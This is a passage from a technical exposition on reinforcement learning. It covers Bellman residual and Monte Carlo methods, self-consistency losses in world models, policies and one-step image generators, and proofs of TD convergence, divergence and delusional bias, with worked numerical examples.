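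Harmon, Baird and Klopf describe the remedy in *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*. The learner draws two next states independently from the same state and action, then computes the error from one and the gradient of the next value from the other. In the example, the error at S is then positive or negative equally often whichever state supplies the gradient, so the values of X and Y don't change on average. This method requires a simulator or a learned model that can sample more than once from the same state and action. A hospital's records can't supply the second sample because they contain only what happened next to each patient. Harmon and colleagues didn't need a second sample because their simulated game of a missile chasing a plane was deterministic.

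The ordinary TD update needs only one next state because it never adjusts the target and its changes to S are correct on average. Fitted Q-evaluation also avoids the problem. Its loss still contains the variance term, but a frozen copy of the network produces the targets, so training the network's weights cannot reduce that term.

### Regression on observed returns

Monte Carlo is the name for learning from observed returns without bootstrapping. Its target is the return G:

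V(s) ← V(s) + α [ G − V(s) ]

This regression performed worst in Sutton's experiment. In the chain it has only advantages, because nothing is random and so the observed returns equal the true values. The table shows one update at A with each method, using the original estimates of 8.1, 5 and 10 and a step size of 0.5.

| Method | Target for A | Estimates the update can move | A, B and C afterwards |
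|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | A | 6.3, 5, 10 |
| Two-step TD | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 | A | 8.1, 5, 10 |
| Bellman residual | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | A and B | 6.3, 6.62, 10 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 | A | 8.1, 5, 10 |

The two-step target uses the estimate for C and the Monte Carlo target uses the reward received there. Both happen to be 10.

When rewards are random, a one-step target can have a smaller error than the observed return, even if it uses a wrong estimate. Suppose a game has 100 steps left, each worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, and there is no discounting. The true value is 0, but the return has a variance of 100, so it is typically about 10 points off. A one-step target contains only one random reward, so its variance is 1. If the estimate for the next state is wrong by 3, the target is also wrong by 3 on average, and its expected squared error is 1 + 9 =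 10, compared with 100 for the return. If we average the targets from 100 games without correcting the estimate, the expected squared errors fall to 9.01 for the one-step target and 1 for the return. More data reduces the variance of both, but not the bias from the wrong estimate.

That estimate also improves during training. If the learner uses a table and keeps visiting every state, the bias eventually disappears, which is why bootstrapping could perform better in the random walk. The bias can persist when the network cannot represent the right values, or when the data never correct the later estimate.

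Monte Carlo also has a limitation, since an observed return measures the policy that produced it. Suppose one patient's condition changes from X to Y and the doctor then chooses a poor treatment. Another patient reaches Y by a different route and does well on a better treatment. The only return observed from X is bad. Q-learning can combine the two records, because its target for X uses the highest estimate at Y, which comes from the second patient's record. The same maximum will select a treatment that neither doctor tried if the network happens to give it a higher value.

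## Self-consistency losses for world models, policies and generative models

In temporal-difference learning, the environment supplies the rewards and the network learns only the values. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts the reward and next state for each action so that the agent can train on simulated transitions. If one loss trains both the values and the predicted rewards, the agent can minimize it by predicting zero for both everywhere, which satisfies the Bellman equation exactly. Every self-consistency loss, meaning a loss that penalizes disagreement between a model's own outputs, carries some risk of this kind of collapse. The methods below differ mainly in how they prevent it.

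### A world model and its values

The usual way to combine a world model with a value function is Dyna, an algorithm from 1991. It fits the model to real transitions, then updates the values on transitions that the model imagines. The model never changes to suit the values. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, tried letting the two adjust to each other. Their loss has two parts:

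total loss = loss on real experience + self-consistency loss on imagined experience

The self-consistency loss is the squared Bellman difference along an imagined path, where hats mark learned quantities:

( r̂(s, a) + γ v̂(s′) − v̂(s) )²

They compared three versions of the loss. The "residual" version lets training change everything in the brackets. The "direct" version holds the target r̂ + γv̂(s′) fixed, as a TD update does. The "reverse" version holds v̂(s) fixed and changes the target.

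Take state C from the earlier chain, where leaving C gives a real reward of 10 and ends the episode. Suppose the model correctly predicts that reward, but the value function puts C at 6. With half the squared error and a step size of 0.5, one update does the following:

| Version | Predicted reward afterwards | Value of C afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 8 | 8 |
| Direct | 10 | 8 |
| Reverse | 8 | 6 |

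The residual update has removed the disagreement, but both numbers are now wrong. Training on real transitions then has to move the reward prediction back to 10.

The direct version does not change the reward model, but it does change the model's predictions of states. After the first imagined step, it corrects the value of a predicted state, so training can close the gap by changing either that state's value or which state the model predicts.

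The first tests used tables, in random environments with 20 states and 4 actions. When the task was to estimate the values of a random policy, the direct version learned faster than Dyna, the residual version did not help, and the reverse version hurt performance. The differences were smaller when the agent also had to choose its actions.

Farquhar and colleagues then added the losses to Muesli, a DeepMind agent that learns a world model with a neural network. On five Atari games and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the direct version learned faster than plain Muesli in all but one environment. The residual version did even worse than it had in the tabular experiments. The researchers conjecture that the model and values came to agree in a trivial way instead of fitting the real data, which a flexible network makes easier, but they did not check this directly. The reverse version can also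 distort the reward model, yet it helped in several of these environments, so exposing the reward model to the loss can't be the whole explanation.

On the full set of 57 Atari games, the direct version modestly improved the median score. It also beat the baseline at Go on a 9×9 board. The benefit depended on sampling fresh actions for the imagined paths, and replaying the actions the agent had taken worked considerably worse. Performance fell when the imagined paths ran beyond about five steps, the length over which real data had trained the model. When the researchers added noise to the initial reward predictions in the tables, the joint update suffered more than Dyna, because a wrong reward could now also damage the transition model and, through it, further damage the values.

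### Values and policy along a path

A policy can be part of the agreement too. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random. Choosing an action that has probability π(a|s) earns an extra −τ log π(a|s), where the temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. In an environment without chance, the best policy under this objective and its values satisfy

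V(s) = r + γ V(s′) − τ log π(a|s)

for every action. The ordinary optimality equation equates V(s) with r + γV(s′) only for the best action. Here, a poor action has a low probability and therefore a large bonus, which makes up the difference exactly.

Suppose a state offers two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and both end the episode. With τ = 1, the value of the state is log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31, and the best policy picks the actions with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. The equation gives 1 + 0.31 = 1.31 for the better action and 0 + 1.31 = 1.31 for the worse one.

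Because the equation holds for every action, it can be added up along any path of d steps:

V(s₀) = Σ γʲ [ rⱼ − τ log π(aⱼ|sⱼ) ] + γᵈ V(s_d)

The sum runs over the steps from j = 0 to d − 1. The equation holds whichever policy chose the actions. The log-probabilities correct for reward lost to past exploration, which multi-step Q-learning leaves uncorrected in its targets. Path consistency learning (PCL) squares the difference between the two sides of the equation and trains the value network and the policy to reduce it.

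The recorded rewards and the requirement that the probabilities in each state add up to 1 constrain the method. Constant values satisfy the equation only when they are correct. Nachum and colleagues prove that any values and policy that satisfy it for all states and actions are optimal for the objective with the bonus.

The requirement that consistency hold for all actions is important. Suppose that in the example the data contain only the action with a reward of 1. A value of 3 and a probability of 0.135 for that action fit the data perfectly, since −log 0.135 is 2 and adding the reward of 1 gives 3. The remaining 86 percent of the probability goes to the action missing from the data, so a policy can be perfectly consistent on the data and still usually choose an action that was never tried.

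PCL does not stop any gradients, so it adjusts the values at both ends of a path. Bellman residual minimization does the same, and both methods are biased when the environment is random. Nachum and colleagues acknowledge this bias and cite remedies that others have proposed. One of their test environments is a decision tree 20 levels deep, where the bias cannot arise because each choice has a fixed result. The other tasks included copying strings, reversing them and adding numbers in base 3.

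They compared PCL with A3C, which trains a policy and a value network on fresh data, and with a version of DQN. They tuned each method and then ran it five times per task, or ten times on the tree. PCL and A3C performed similarly on copying and reversing, but PCL did clearly better on the tree and on addition. DQN did worse than PCL on every task. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a successor, Trust-PCL, which adds a relative-entropy term to the objective to stabilize learning from old data.

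### From noise to an image in one step

Diffusion models, the basis of many image generators, learn to remove noise from pictures. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, which can take dozens or hundreds of evaluations of the network. In the version that matters here, there is no randomness after the start, so each noise pattern leads along a fixed path to one image. Song, Dhariwal and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency Models*, train a network f to jump from any point on such a path straight to its end. Its outputs at any two points on the same path must then agree:

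f(x at time t, t) = f(x at time t′, t′)

A network that always produces a black image satisfies this. To rule that out, they impose a boundary condition: at the lowest noise level, the output must equal the input. They build it into the formula for the network,

f(x, t) = c_skip(t) x + c_out(t) F(x, t)

where F is an ordinary neural network, and at the lowest noise level c_skip is 1 and c_out is 0. No setting of the weights can violate the condition. It has the same role as the reward at the end of the chain from A to B to C. The output one step from the end must match a known image, the output two steps away must match that one, and so on back to pure noise.

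For each update, Song and colleagues add noise to a real image, then use one step of an existing diffusion model to remove a little of the noise. They train their network so that its output for the noisier image matches the output for the slightly cleaner one. As in DQN, the target comes from a target network, but this one changes a little after every update. They report that using this target network greatly stabilizes training.

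Consistency models can also be trained without a diffusion model. This version adds the same noise to the same image in two different amounts and treats the results as neighbouring points on a path. Many images could have produced the same noisy picture, so the true path follows an average over all of them. *Improving Consistency Models with Generator-Augmented Flows* (2024) explains that this training replaces the average with an estimate from a single sample. A TD update similarly uses one sampled next state instead of averaging over all possible next states.

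Song and colleagues prove that if the loss computed using a diffusion model reaches zero, and the network is reasonably smooth, its outputs differ from the ends of the diffusion model's paths by an amount that shrinks with the step size. The guarantee covers only how closely the network matches the diffusion model, so any mistakes in that model remain.

The standard score for generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares their statistics with those of real images; lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, the version that learned from a diffusion model scored 3.55 in one step and 2.93 in two. A good diffusion model scored 2.04 with 35 network evaluations. The version trained without a diffusion model scored 8.70 in one step.

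### Two steps that equal one

Frans, Hafner and colleagues (2024), in *One Step Diffusion via Shortcut Models*, give the network the desired step size d as an extra input. Its output s(x, t, d) is a direction, and the jump from x lands at x + d × s. A step of size 2d must land in the same place as two steps of size d:

s(x, t, 2d) = ½ s(x, t, d) + ½ s(x′, t + d, d), where x′ = x + d s(x, t, d)

Let a single number stand for the image. Starting at 0, a half-size step has direction 2 and lands at 1. From there, another half-size step has direction 4 and lands at 3. The full step must therefore have direction 3.

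A network that outputs 5 for every input also satisfies the equation, since 5 = 2.5 + 2.5. To prevent this, a second loss at step size zero trains the output to match the difference between a real image and the random noise paired with it. On average, this difference gives the right direction for a very small step. Frans and colleagues use about three quarters of each training batch for this loss and one quarter for the agreement loss. In the agreement loss, the two small steps form the target, and the gradient passes only through the prediction for the large step.

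Errors in the small steps affect the large one in two ways. Suppose the first half-size step has direction 2.4 when it should have 2. It lands at 1.2, where the right direction might be 4.2, so the target for the full step becomes (2.4 + 4.2)/2 = 3.3. This target is 0.3 too high, with 0.2 coming directly from the error in the first step and 0.1 from starting the second step in the wrong place. If the second step's direction were also 0.4 too high, the total error would rise to 0.5. Averaging removes only errors that cancel, and there is no discount factor to shrink the rest.

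The network also fits each target imperfectly, so each doubling of the step size adds a new error. Frans and colleagues limit these errors because they need only seven doublings to get from a step of 1/128 to a full step, whereas a consistency model passes information along the path one small step at a time.

They trained several methods with the same architecture on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at 256×256 pixels. The FID scores were:

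| Method | 128 steps | 4 steps | 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching (small steps only) | 17.3 | 108.2 | 324.8 |
| Consistency training without a diffusion model | 42.8 | 43.0 | 69.7 |
| Shortcut model | 15.5 | 28.3 | 40.3 |

Progressive distillation, which trains a series of networks to take ever larger steps, did slightly better in one step, at 35.6, but could no longer generate well in many steps. A larger shortcut model scored 10.6 in one step and 3.8 in 128. The two scores would be equal if the model's large and small steps agreed perfectly, so the gap shows the inconsistency that remained after training.

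The method also works for policies that produce robot actions by removing noise. On a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, a shortcut policy scored 0.87 with one denoising step. The original diffusion policy scored 0.95 with 100 steps and 0.12 with one.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

MeanFlow, from Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*, lets the two smaller steps have different lengths. Its network predicts u, the average velocity between two times r and t on the path, where time now runs from the image at 0 to noise at 1. Displacements add up, so for any time s in between,

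(t − r) u(from t to r) = (t − s) u(from t to s) + (s − r) u(from s to r)

If s moves ever closer to t, this becomes

u = v − (t − r) du/dt

where v is the velocity at time t and du/dt is how fast u changes along the path. The data supply v as the difference between noise and a real image. The network supplies du/dt, and training holds the whole right-hand side fixed. When r equals t, the last term disappears and only the anchor remains.

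Geng and colleagues note that the average velocity exists independently of any network, so a network that learns it accurately is automatically consistent. Training therefore has a well-defined goal, but it still bootstraps, because the target contains the network's own derivative. MeanFlow reached a one-step FID of 3.43 on ImageNet at 256×256, compared with 10.6 for the larger shortcut model.

In *Understanding, Accelerating, and Improving MeanFlow Training*, published later in 2025, Kim, Go and colleagues measured how small and large steps affect each other. They added random noise to the training target for the velocity v, with the noise scaled to 3 percent of the target's length, and did not change the loss for larger steps. One-step images became much worse. Noise that averages to zero doesn't change the best fit under a squared loss, so the damage probably came from an unsteady training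 signal rather than a wrong target.

The target is fixed within each update, but the same weights produce small and large steps, so training the large steps can also spoil the small steps they depend on. Kim and colleagues took a network that had already learned v and trained it only on average velocities. Gaps of 0.1 to 0.3 between the two times improved the images it generated in 32 steps, but larger gaps seriously degraded them. Kim and colleagues therefore emphasized small gaps early in training and gave all gaps equal weight later, which lowered the one-step FID from 3.43 to 2.87 with the same architecture.

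*Improved Mean Flows* (2025) started from a smaller MeanFlow model with an FID of 6.17. A better training objective lowered the FID to 5.68, about a quarter of the total improvement, and changes to how the network receives its guidance and other inputs lowered it further to 4.09.

By May 2026, a different approach had beaten these scores. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports a one-step FID of 1.29 on the same benchmark, better than the MeanFlow-based methods in its comparison and most diffusion models using up to 250 steps. The method uses a pretrained network to extract image features, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training loss.

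### Anchors, gradients and coverage

*On the Design of One-step Diffusion via Shortcutting Flow Paths* (2025) writes the earlier image methods as a single loss, the distance between a one-step prediction and a two-step target with its gradient stopped. A TD update has nearly the same form, except that the environment supplies the first step and the network estimates the rest.

| Method | What must agree | Anchor | What the agreement loss can change |
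|---|---|---|---|
| World model and values, direct version | An imagined state's value and the predicted reward plus next value | Losses on real experience | The value and the predicted state |
| Path consistency | Values at both ends of a path and the policy in between | Recorded rewards, probabilities that add up to 1 | Both values and the policy |
| Consistency models | Outputs at neighbouring points on a path | Output equals input at the lowest noise level | The output at the noisier point |
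| Shortcut models | One large step and two half-size steps | Real images and noise, at step size zero | The large step |
| MeanFlow | Average velocity and its own rate of change | Real images and noise, at every step | The predicted average velocity |

Stopping the gradient prevents training from moving the target towards the prediction, so that information flows from the anchored side to the other. It does not remove the constant solutions, since a shortcut model that outputs 5 everywhere has an agreement loss of zero with or without it. In MeanFlow, stopping the gradient also avoids differentiating through a derivative, which a full gradient would require. *Modular MeanFlow* (2025) describes stopping the gradient as trading accuracy for stability and calls the full-gradient version the original, although Geng and colleagues' MeanFlow loss stops the gradient.

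Real training leaves some disagreement, so a guarantee that requires zero loss is of limited use. In *Convergence Of Consistency Model With Multistep Sampling Under General Data Assumptions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume only that consistency holds approximately on the training distribution. They prove that the generated samples are still close to the real distribution if extreme values are rare enough in the data.

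Image generators can readily meet that condition. Developers can add any amount of noise to the training images, so training can cover every noise level, including the pure noise from which generation starts. During training, shortcut models also take their second small step from wherever the first one ends. An agent learning from a fixed dataset can't fill its gaps this way, because adding noise to the transitions it has does not produce the missing ones.

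## Proofs about convergence and divergence

If an algorithm keeps a separate table entry for every state and action and updates all the entries exactly, its values always converge to the true ones. The proof is short, but it doesn't apply when the estimates share weights. In that case, whether training converges depends largely on which states it updates and how often.

### Exact updates of every state

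If the entries of two tables of Q-values differ by at most d, then replacing every entry in both tables with the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation produces tables that differ by at most γd. For any state and action, the two new entries contain the same expected reward, which cancels when we subtract one from the other. This leaves γ times the expected difference between the original tables' highest values in the next state. Those highest values differ by at most d in every state, so their expected difference is also at most d.

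Now let one of the tables hold the true values. The update leaves it unchanged, because the true values satisfy the equation. The largest error in the other table therefore shrinks by at least a factor of γ in each sweep:

largest error after k sweeps ≤ γᵏ × largest error at the start

When the discount factor γ is below 1, the exact Bellman update is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest difference between any two value estimates by at most γ. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) derives convergence from Banach's fixed-point theorem, which says that repeating a contraction leads to the same solution from any starting point. Cutting the largest error to a hundredth takes at most 44 sweeps when γ is 0.9 and 459 when γ is 0.99.

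Individual estimates can still get worse along the way, as A's did in the earlier chain from A to B to C. But the largest error in that chain fell from 4 to 3.6 in the first round, as the formula requires.

The argument also covers the version of the equation that rewards random choices, which path consistency learning uses. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that replacing the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials gives a contraction with the same factor. Tabular Q-learning uses only sampled transitions, but it also converges to the true values if it keeps trying every action in every state and gradually reduces its step size.

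### On-policy learning with linear features

The simplest kind of function approximation is linear. A programmer chooses features, which are fixed numbers describing each state, and the algorithm learns one weight for each:

V(s) = w₁ φ₁(s) + w₂ φ₂(s) + …

A Bellman update usually produces values that no choice of weights can represent exactly, so the algorithm uses the closest fit. In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy outline a proof, published in full in 1997, that TD learning still converges in this setting. The proof assumes that the data come from one endless run of the policy being evaluated, that the run keeps returning to every state, that no feature is a combination of the others, and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

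The proof measures error as a root mean square in which each state counts in proportion to how often the agent visits it. If no weights can represent the true values, the limit satisfies

final error ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × smallest error any weights could achieve

Here λ is the parameter from Sutton's random-walk experiment that determines how far back each update reaches. When γ is 0.99, the factor is 100 for λ = 0, 10.9 for λ = 0.9, and 1 for λ = 1. If some weights represent the true values exactly, the right-hand side is zero and TD converges to those values for any λ.

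The bound is only an upper limit on the error, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy took it as a strong hint that larger values of λ give more accurate results. Sutton's experiment had favoured small values, but it used a table and very little data. The bound covers the error that remains after unlimited data, which comes only from the limitations of the features.

### The role of the visited distribution

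The proof works because, in the long run, transitions end in each state as often as they start there. If an agent spends 30 percent of its time in a state, then 30 percent of its transitions start there and 30 percent end there, so training updates that state's value as often as it uses the value in a target.

When states are weighted by how often the policy visits them in the long run, the mean squared error is the same over next states as over current states. A Bellman update replaces each state's error with γ times the average error of the states that follow it. Averaging cannot increase a mean square, so the root-mean-square error after the update is at most γ times what it was before. Finding the closest fit then cannot push two sets of values further apart, provided the fit uses the same weights, so the two steps together are still a contraction.

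TD's convergence guarantee holds only when states are sampled in proportion to how often they are visited. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove that for every other sampling distribution, there is some environment and some set of features for which TD diverges, meaning its estimates grow without limit.

### A two-state counterexample

Their best-known example has only one weight, w. The version Kang works through has two states. The first always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. The estimated values are w for the first state and 2w for the second. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero, and w = 0 represents them exactly.

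Suppose training updates only the first state. The target is γ × 2w and the estimate is w, so each update changes w in proportion to

2γw − w = (2γ − 1)w

If γ is above one half, every update moves w further from zero. With γ at 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, so after 50 updates w is 107 times its starting value. This happens because raising the first state's estimate towards its target raises the target by nearly twice as much, and no update corrects the second state's estimate.

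An update at the second state compares 2w with a target of 2γw, which pulls w back towards zero. The pull is weak when γ is close to 1:

| States that training updates | Change in w is proportional to | With γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first | (2γ − 1)w | +0.98w |
| Each state once | (6γ − 5)w | +0.94w |
| Only the second | −4(1 − γ)w | −0.04w |

It takes about 25 updates at the second state to undo one at the first. An agent that follows the transitions makes enough of them, because it leaves the first state after one step and then stays in the second. Data that contain both states equally often provide too few. Baird's 1995 example has the same kind of mismatch. It updates all states equally often, although an agent in that environment would visit some more often than others, and the estimates diverge.

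The two-state example also shows why the contraction argument for tables fails when the estimates share a weight. With w = 1, the estimates are 1 and 2. An exact Bellman update gives both states a target of 1.98, which reduces the largest error from 2 to 1.98. But no single weight can produce 1.98 for both states. If both states count equally in the fit, the best weight is w = 1.188, which gives estimates of 1.188 and 2.376. The update reduces the largest error by 1 percent, but fitting the weight then increases it by 20 percent.

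Van Hasselt and colleagues confirm that the example still diverges with a target network, only more slowly. If training fits the frozen targets completely before each copy, every copy multiplies w by 1.188.

They also show that one more trainable parameter can stop the divergence. When they changed the estimate from wφ, where φ is 1 or 2, to w(φ + u), where u is also trained, the values at first grew enormously but then returned to zero. A large network has many such extra parameters, so the example proves that divergence is possible but not that it is likely. In their own tests on Atari games, the values never grew without bound.

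### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the "deadly triad". In the two-state example, removing any one of the three prevents the divergence. A table would store the two values separately, so raising one would not raise the other. Regression on observed returns would have a fixed target of zero. On-policy data would contain enough updates at the second state to prevent divergence.

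The triad does not guarantee divergence, since the version with the extra parameter has all three ingredients and converges. Divergence can also occur without all three. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy mention an example that diverges on on-policy data because its estimates depend nonlinearly on the weights. They describe that function as somewhat contrived, and in 1996 they left open whether a neural network could diverge in the same way.

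### Algorithms that restore convergence

One response to divergence is to change the algorithm. Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie (2025), in *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains*, review the options and their drawbacks. Baird's residual method is stable, but it is slow and needs two samples of the next state. Least-squares TD solves for the weights directly, but the work per step grows with the square of the number of weights. A million weights would require a matrix with a trillion entries.

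Importance sampling gives more weight to transitions that are more likely under the policy being evaluated than in the data. If that policy always takes an action that appears in only a tenth of the data, each such transition gets a weight of ten. The weights multiply, so ten of these steps in a row get a weight of ten billion, and a few rare sequences can dominate the estimate.

Gradient TD methods, which Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2008 and 2009, keep the cost per step low and need only one next state. They minimize the projected Bellman error, which is the gap between the current estimates and the closest fit to their Bellman targets. One version, TD with gradient correction, learns a second set of weights h that predicts the TD error δ from the features:

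w ← w + α [ δ φ − γ (h·φ) φ′ ]

h ← h + β [ δ − h·φ ] φ

Here φ and φ′ are the features of the current and next states, and h·φ is the predicted TD error. The first line without its last term is the ordinary TD update. The last term adjusts the next state's estimate, as Bellman residual minimization does, but it uses the predicted error instead of the observed one. The prediction averages over many transitions, so randomness in the next state does not bias the update.

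In the two-state example with updates only at the first state, h settles at (2γ − 1)w. The change in w is then proportional to

(2γ − 1)w − 2γ(2γ − 1)w = −(2γ − 1)²w

This update always points towards zero. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, 50 updates now shrink w to less than a hundredth of its initial size.

The method requires the programmer to maintain twice as many weights and tune a second step size. It converges to the point where the projected Bellman error is zero, but it lacks on-policy TD's guarantee about how far that point is from the true values, because the 1997 bound on that distance requires on-policy data. In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues observed that practitioners had not widely adopted these methods.

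### Reversible Markov chains

Overmars and colleagues restrict the environment rather than change the algorithm. They assume the process is reversible, which means that in the long run it moves from any state i to any state j as often as from j to i. Random walks and many queueing models have this property.

Their theorem compares two processes, the one whose values we want and the one that determines which states the data contain. Both must be reversible and allow the same transitions. For each pair of neighbouring states, divide the probability of moving one way by the probability of moving back. If this ratio never differs between the two processes by more than a factor of c, ordinary off-policy TD with λ at 0 converges whenever

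γ < 2/(c + 1)

With on-policy data, c is 1 and any γ below 1 is allowed, which agrees with the 1997 result. The condition quickly becomes stricter as the processes become less alike. The ratios may differ by up to 22 percent when γ is 0.9, but by only 2 percent when γ is 0.99.

Knowing more about the environment lets us prove convergence for a larger γ. Suppose we want the values of a walk that steps left or right with equal probability, but our data come from a walk that goes right twice as often as left. The general theorem guarantees convergence for γ below 0.67. Overmars and colleagues prove a tighter bound for simple walks like this one, and here it allows any γ below 0.8. In their numerical tests, the condition that ensures convergence held well beyond these limits, so the bounds are conservative.

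The theorem requires every transition in the process whose values we want to have some chance of happening in reverse, which is a weaker condition than full reversibility. This excludes the two-state example, where nothing leads back to the first state, and chess, where no move can undo a capture. The theorem also assumes that each next state comes from the process under evaluation, even though another process chooses the starting states. Records of another policy's actions may not meet this condition.

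### Neural networks

A network's features change as it learns, so the linear proofs do not apply directly. Achiam and colleagues approximate one small step of deep Q-learning as

new Q = Q + α K D (Bellman target − Q)

The matrix D records how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. K describes how strongly an update to one estimate changes each of the others. When the estimates are stored in a table, K is diagonal because updating one estimate doesn't change the others.

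They prove that this step is a contraction if α is small enough and, for every state and action i,

(1 + γ) × spillover from all other updates ≤ (1 − γ) × effect of i's own updates

Both the spillover and the direct effect are weighted by how often each update occurs. With γ at 0.99, the spillover can be at most half a percent of the direct effect, and a network that generalizes so little would be almost a lookup table. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive and doubt that this kind of analysis can explain why even linear TD usually works. In 2019 they knew of no convergence guarantee for standard deep Q-learning, though others had proved some results for a closely related method that repeatedly fits a network to fixed targets.

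Kang explained in June 2026 why fixed targets are not enough for a general proof. Each round of fitting has one best answer with linear features, but a neural network may have several, and training can get stuck at a worse one, so the targets do not determine the next set of values. Even if we specify which answer to take, the combined step of updating and fitting need not be a contraction. Kang concluded that a proof would need assumptions "far beyond what is verifiable in practice" and recommended replacing bootstrapping with a corrected form of Bellman residual minimization that he helped develop.

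### Delusional bias

Convergence does not guarantee a good policy. In *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018), Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier identify a separate problem, which they call delusional bias. Q-learning takes the maximum at each next state independently, which assumes that the agent will choose the highest-valued action there. Each of these choices may be possible under some setting of the network's weights even when no single setting produces them all. The targets then describe a policy that the network cannot express.

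The example has four states in a row and no discounting. In each state the agent can go or stop. Going leads to the next state, except in state 4, where it earns 2 and ends the episode. Stopping in states 2, 3 or 4 ends the episode with no reward. Stopping in state 1 earns 0.3 and has a 10 percent chance of taking the agent to state 4 instead of ending the episode. The best plan is to go every time, which earns 2.

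The Q-values depend on just two weights:

| State and action | Q-value | With w₁ = −2, w₂ = 0.5 | Where Q-learning settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, go | 0.8 w₁ | −1.6 | −0.188 |
| 1, stop | w₂ | 0.5 | 0.279 |
| 2, go | 0.8 w₁ | −1.6 | −0.188 |
| 2, stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, go | −w₁ | 2 | 0.235 |
| 3, stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, go | −w₁ | 2 | 0.235 |
| 4, stop | w₂ | 0.5 | 0.279 |

The agent goes from state 2 only if w₁ is positive and from state 3 only if w₁ is negative, so it can never go all the way. The best policy it can express is to stop in state 1 and go if it lands in state 4. This policy is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, and the weights −2 and 0.5 produce it.

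Q-learning does not stay at those weights. State 3 appears to be worth 2, so the target for going from state 2 is also 2, while the current estimate is −1.6. The update raises w₁ to close the gap. But state 3 appeared to be worth 2 only because w₁ was so low, so each update also lowers the target. When the agent picks a random action half the time, Q-learning settles at w₁ ≈ −0.235 and w₂ ≈ 0.279. The estimate for going from state 4 is now slightly below the one for stopping there. The agent stops in both states and earns 0.3.

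The order of training can make the delusion worse. If an algorithm trains on state 4 first, then 3, 2 and 1, and fits each batch exactly, it ends with w₁ = 2.5. The estimated value of going from state 1 is then 2, but the agent would stop at state 3 and earn nothing. Sutton had recommended working backwards through a database. That order is good for a table, but it causes the most severe delusion in this example.

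Double Q-learning does not address this problem, because it corrects for noise in the estimates and there is none here. More data does not help either. Lu and colleagues add that any network of fixed size has some combination of choices it cannot express. However, a large network will not necessarily meet such a combination in its data.

### Removing delusional bias

Lu and colleagues propose storing several possible values for each state and action, each with the settings of the weights that would lead the agent to make the choices that the value assumes. An update combines two values only if at least one setting is compatible with both. In the example, the value of 2 for going from state 2 disappears, because no setting makes the agent go from both state 2 and state 3. When training ends, the algorithm picks the best remaining value for the starting state, along with weights that achieve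 it, which here gives the policy worth 0.5.

The method provably finds the best policy the weights can express, provided it can use a table and test whether a set of choices is compatible. In tests on small grids with random features, ordinary methods learned policies worth nothing in 9 out of 10 trials on a 4×4 grid and in all 10 on a 5×5 grid, while the new method came close to the best possible result.

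The exact method is impractical for large problems because it needs an entry for every state and action, and each entry can contain many alternatives. The number of alternatives grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the exponent depends on the complexity of the approximator. Testing whether choices are compatible is easy with linear features but NP-hard for neural networks, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

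In *ConQUR*, Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020) developed an approximation that takes less computation. It adds a penalty whenever the network rates another action above the one used to compute its training targets, and it trains several networks whose targets are based on different actions. They retrained only the last layer of networks that had already learned to play 59 Atari games. The average score rose by 189 percent, but about half a dozen games with very large gains contributed heavily to that figure.

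In a fairer comparison, Su and colleagues retrained the same number of networks without the penalty. Their method was at least 10 percent better in 16 games and more than 1 percent worse in 8. They conclude that delusional bias occurs in practice. The evidence is indirect, because a penalty that keeps action choices stable could help for other reasons.

### Correct values with the worst policy

A similar failure is possible without any bootstrapping. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, describe an agent that alternates between learning the exact returns of its current policy and switching to whichever action then looks best. The agent starts at A and chooses between two paths:

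- left through B and D, with rewards of 0, 1 and −1, for a total of 0
- right through C and E, with rewards of 0, −1 and 3, for a total of 2

The approximator has one shared value for B and E and another for C and D. Suppose the agent is going right. It correctly learns that C is worth 2 and E is worth 3, but this also sets B to 3. B now looks better than C, so the agent switches to going left. There it correctly learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth −1, which also sets C to −1. Left still looks better, so the agent never goes right again.

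The agent ends up with the worse of its two policies wherever it starts, even though its approximator can express the better one and evaluate it without error. All its estimates along the left path are correct and satisfy the Bellman equation for the policy it follows. Its only relevant mistake is the estimate for C, which it no longer visits, so collecting more data with the same policy will not correct that estimate.

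## Proofs about value estimates when data are missing

Even if training makes the value estimates satisfy the Bellman equation on every recorded transition, their accuracy still depends on the transitions missing from the data. Fujimoto and colleagues (2022) prove an identity that expresses this dependence exactly.

### Value error as a sum of Bellman errors

We can rearrange the earlier relation between Bellman error and value error as

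value error now = Bellman error now + γ × expected value error one step later

The same equation holds one step later, so we can replace the last term with the next Bellman error plus γ times the value error after that. If we keep going, we get

value error now = expected value of [ ε₀ + γ ε₁ + γ² ε₂ + … ]

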